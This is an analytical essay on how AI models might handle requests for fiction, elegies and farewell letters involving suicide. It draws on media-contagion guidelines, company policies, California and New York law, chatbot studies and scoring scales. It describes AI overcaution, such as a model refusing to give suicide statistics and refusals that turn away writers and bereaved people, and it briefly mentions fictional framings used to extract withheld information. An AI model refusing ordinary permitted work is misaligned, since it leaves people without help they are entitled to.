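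Only three of the studies measured suicides, one in Austria and two in Canada. Their pooled suicide rate was 3% lower after the guidelines, with an interval from 16% lower to 11% higher. This estimate compares average rates before and after, so it also includes the effect of any long-term national trend. Scotti Requena and colleagues think guidelines are unlikely to do harm and probably do some good, which is a fair reason to follow them where the drawbacks are small.

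The Vienna result isn't a clear argument for refusing to write about suicide at all, even though the newspapers there agreed to stop covering cases rather than to cover them differently. Newspaper readers never find out what an editor left out, whereas a person whose request a model refuses knows at once and may take it personally.

### Which advice carries over

*A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* groups reporting advice under four headings: method, location, identification and prominence. The advice on method and location applies directly to generated text, because a reader can copy a detail even if no one else sees it. Prominence hardly applies, since a private story isn't placed on a front page. Identification matters more than it does in a newspaper, because a user can ask for a main character who shares all of their personal details, whereas a reporter can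 leave a few out.

| Advice to journalists | In a text written for one person |
|---|---|
| Leave out the method and location | Applies unchanged |
| Don't blame a single cause | Applies unchanged |
| Say where to get help | Applies if the user may be at risk, but makes little sense under every funeral poem |
| Report stories of coping | Needs adapting, because the user may have asked for a different story |
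| Avoid romantic language | Needs adapting, because good fiction can be beautiful without making death the answer |
| Don't quote farewell notes | Needs adapting, because the model would be writing the note rather than repeating it |
| Take care with bereaved interviewees | Needs adapting, because the bereaved person may be the user |
| Don't repeat stories unduly | Becomes a question of how often the same user returns to the subject |
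| Keep stories off the front page, and avoid sensational headlines and photographs | Has no real equivalent |

A model could easily misapply the advice on coping by adding a cheerful last paragraph to every sad story. WHO warns against making a survivor seem heroic or miraculous, because readers in a crisis may feel that such a recovery is out of their reach. An ending in which the main character calls someone and still has debts is closer to the guidelines than one in which the debts disappear.

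The reasons for not quoting farewell notes also apply only in part to notes written by a model. The concern that a published note reaches people it was never meant for doesn't apply to a private draft. But a model's note, like a real one, could romanticise the death and encourage readers to identify with the person who died, and there is the further danger that someone may use it.

### What the companies allow

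In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT should help an adult who wants a fictional story that depicts a suicide, but should not give instructions for suicide. With teenagers, he said, it should not discuss suicide even for creative writing.

OpenAI has since published principles for users under 18 that call for extra care with self-harm and suicide. This leaves more room for judgement than a ban on these subjects. The company applies its teenage protections through parental controls and when users say at sign-up that they are under 18.

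The principles are part of the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In a 2025 version, OpenAI told models not to encourage or enable self-harm, but also not to change the subject or leave the conversation quickly, since that could seem dismissive. A model can follow both instructions by declining part of a request and continuing to talk.

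Saltz and Leibowicz summarised other companies' published positions as of February 2026. Anthropic limits Claude to adults, tests whether its models agree with users' hopeless thoughts, and uses a classifier to trigger a banner with crisis resources. Google's policy for Gemini prohibits content about dangerous activities. When a prompt seems likely to concern self-harm, Gemini is supposed to show crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. The summary lists no separate rule for fiction at either company.

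Imitation has often been strongest among the young, which is some evidence for treating teenagers differently. But age is a crude measure of vulnerability. Banning the subject for teenagers would turn away a 15-year-old with homework on *Romeo and Juliet*, or one whose brother has died. It would not protect a 45-year-old in danger, or a teenager who gave a false age.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide content, but the law doesn't specify whether a short story counts. New York has required AI companions to have a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts since November 2025.

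These laws deal mainly with the first sign of danger. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, point out that no current law specifies what a chatbot should do when the user declines a referral. To test how chatbots respond, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times.

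Every chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply, but some stopped much sooner than others when the help was refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

However, how often a chatbot repeats a referral doesn't show how attentive it is to the user. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support, which could leave a person relying only on the chatbot.

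Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from getting it. People trained to help in a suicidal crisis learn to ask this, because someone who fears being taken to hospital needs a different answer from someone who can't afford a therapist. Real conversations could go differently, since the scripted user never explained or softened a refusal to get help, and the chatbots ran without the additional instructions that apps may give them. Still, a model that declines to write a story could easily ask this question.

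### The case for writing and the case for refusing

A rule against stories about suicide would stop a model from helping novelists with a subject literature has long dealt with, or helping bereaved people put a death into words. The model would also have to turn away people who use fiction to approach thoughts they can't yet state directly.

Restrictions also tend to block more than intended. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a RAND study in which Gemini would not say how many people in the United States die by suicide each year. They also argue that ending a conversation with someone in crisis may itself cause harm. Judd and colleagues warn that withdrawal can feel like abandonment, and add that a model may also seem dismissive when it fails to acknowledge what someone has disclosed.

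People who favour restriction reply that a death can't be undone, while a writer whose request is refused can still write the scene alone. A company can't see who is reading, and so many people use its models that even a very rare harm would happen repeatedly. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, and on this view an AI company shouldn't be allowed to treat the lack of studies as permission.

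Refusing to write about death for people at risk of suicide is not known to be safe. Suppose 1,000 of them ask for stories about their own deaths, and the stories would lead one person to die who would otherwise have lived. Refusing all 1,000 saves that person. But if the refusals convince a few others that nobody will listen, and one of them dies as a result, refusing has saved no lives overall and has turned away everyone else as well. Nobody knows how many deaths either policy would cause, so caution alone can't show which is better.

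Caution is easier to justify for particular content, such as a suicide method or a death that solves all of a character's problems. A model can leave these out without refusing the whole story. The remaining disagreement is mostly about users who want the death scene itself and whose own circumstances closely resemble those in it.

### Four requests

If a novelist asks for a chapter in which a man dies by suicide and his sister finds out, the model should write it, but leave out the method and let the reader see possibilities that the man overlooks. It doesn't need to add a crisis line to every draft.

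If the novelist wants the method to be technically accurate, the model should still decline that part, because people have used fictional framings to obtain information that a model had withheld. Other warning signs are less clear. The man's job and debts may start to match what the novelist has said about their own life, or each revision may remove another person who cares about him. Writers often borrow from their own lives, so the model should ask how the writer is if it sees one such sign, and ask directly about suicide if it sees several.

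An elegy for a grandmother is the easiest case. Contagion research offers no reason to treat it as dangerous, and adding a crisis number would suggest that ordinary grief is an emergency. If the poem is for someone who died by suicide, more care makes sense, because WHO notes that some people bereaved by suicide are at greater risk themselves. WHO's advice on celebrities also works well here: write about the person's life and what their death has meant to others, and leave out how they died. If the mourner writes about joining the dead person, the model should ask whether they are thinking about suicide.

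The third user, Daniel, has mentioned losing his job and his marriage. He asks for a story in which a man called Daniel, with the same losses, dies by suicide. The research on mental images gives some reason to worry about showing him a vivid account of his own death. Asking directly about suicide appears to do no harm, so the model should first ask him whether he is thinking about it.

If Daniel says he is thinking about suicide, the story can wait, and the model should talk with him about his safety and who could be with him. If he says he isn't, he may well be telling the truth, since autobiographical fiction is common, but the model can't check. A reasonable compromise is to write honestly about the losses and leave the ending open, without writing the death.

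That compromise harms Daniel's work if he is a serious writer who needs the scene. A long-standing manuscript or a writing class would make that more likely. Giving away possessions, saying goodbye to people, setting a date or mentioning an earlier attempt would strongly suggest that he is at risk of suicide. The model could also ask what he wants the story to do for him. The Melbourne therapists first checked that a patient's image wasn't a deterrent, and a model that just gives Daniel a happier ending skips that step.

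Whether a model should write a farewell letter depends mostly on context. A woman with a terminal illness who wants to write to her children should get patient, practical help. A screenwriter usually doesn't need the full text of a letter, because the scene can show a brother reading it and what he does next. When someone asks for a farewell letter to their family without explaining why, the model should ask whether they are thinking about suicide. It should not write the letter if they are, or if their answer leaves real doubt.

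The model can offer to help write a different message that tells a friend how bad things are and asks them to come over. Clinicians do something similar in safety planning, where they work with the patient to write down warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. A terminal diagnosis doesn't rule out a suicidal crisis, so the model should still notice if the woman's letter shifts from goodbyes to plans for her death.

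| Request | Cost of being too cautious | Cost of being too willing |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist's scene | A writer loses a chapter, or moves to a model with fewer safeguards | A person at risk receives a vivid story that they said was for a novel |
| Elegy | A mourner learns that their grief looks like a danger | Very little, unless the mourner is thinking of dying too |
| Story about Daniel | Someone trying to disclose suicidal thoughts is turned away and may not try again | He receives a picture of his own death in which it seems to help |
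| Farewell letter | A dying parent loses time and energy they can't spare | The model helps someone prepare for suicide |

In the last two cases, asking a direct question risks much less harm than either mistake. A dying parent can answer it in a few seconds, and someone in danger may be relieved that it came up. The question does less good if the model asks it by rote and then writes the same text whatever the answer.

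### Scoring what a model writes

A company that adopted rules like these would need to check whether its models followed them. It could start with TEMPOS, a scale that Sorensen and colleagues built for news reports. The scale has ten criteria, including method detail, glamorisation and information about help. A rater gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, leaves out any that don't apply, and converts the total into a percentage.

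Three of the criteria (factual accuracy, visual content and details of a note) make little sense for most short stories. The other seven are worth 14 points. A story that describes the method in detail but fully meets the other six criteria loses two points and scores 86%. A story that leaves the method out but lists no sources of help and has a slightly romantic tone loses three points and scores 79%.

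The story that includes the method gets the better score, which is also above the 75% average for the news articles that Sorensen and colleagues rated. The problem is that every criterion counts equally, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a future version could weight some criteria more heavily. For a language model, it would be simpler to treat method detail as an automatic failure and score the other criteria separately.

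Raters also have to agree. They agreed almost perfectly on method detail, with a kappa of 0.94, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was only 0.17 for glamorisation, although the raters gave the same score to 76% of the articles. Hardly any articles glamorised suicide, so two people who gave nearly every article full marks would often agree by chance. Fiction would contain more borderline cases, so it would better test whether people can recognise romanticisation.

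Nobody can rate millions of stories by hand, so companies would need automated classifiers. Metzler and colleagues trained models on 3,202 labelled tweets, and the best model put about 73% of new tweets into the right one of six categories. The models did worst on posts about suicidal thoughts and attempts, scoring 0.55 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The other categories scored between 0.69 and 0.85. The scheme also classed fiction as "irrelevant", along with history and general opinions, so it would have excluded the stories at issue here.

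Those models date from 2022, and current language models would probably do better. Nepal and colleagues found that a language model and a human rater agreed on 90.9% of judgements about chatbots' replies, but that figure covers only the types of judgement the researchers kept because the two had agreed well enough on them.

Even a good classifier will raise many false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests for writing about death come from people writing about their own suicide. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 90 people correctly and 495 by mistake. The 495 lose very little if the model responds to a flag by asking a question, but if it refuses, it turns away more than five people flagged by mistake for each one flagged correctly.

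TEMPOS and most classifiers also score one text at a time. They could give the same high score to a quiet, well-made story about a man called Daniel whether the request came from a novelist or from Daniel himself. Telling the two apart requires the whole conversation, including what the user said about their life and how the story changed through revisions, but even that wouldn't show how Daniel felt after reading the story.
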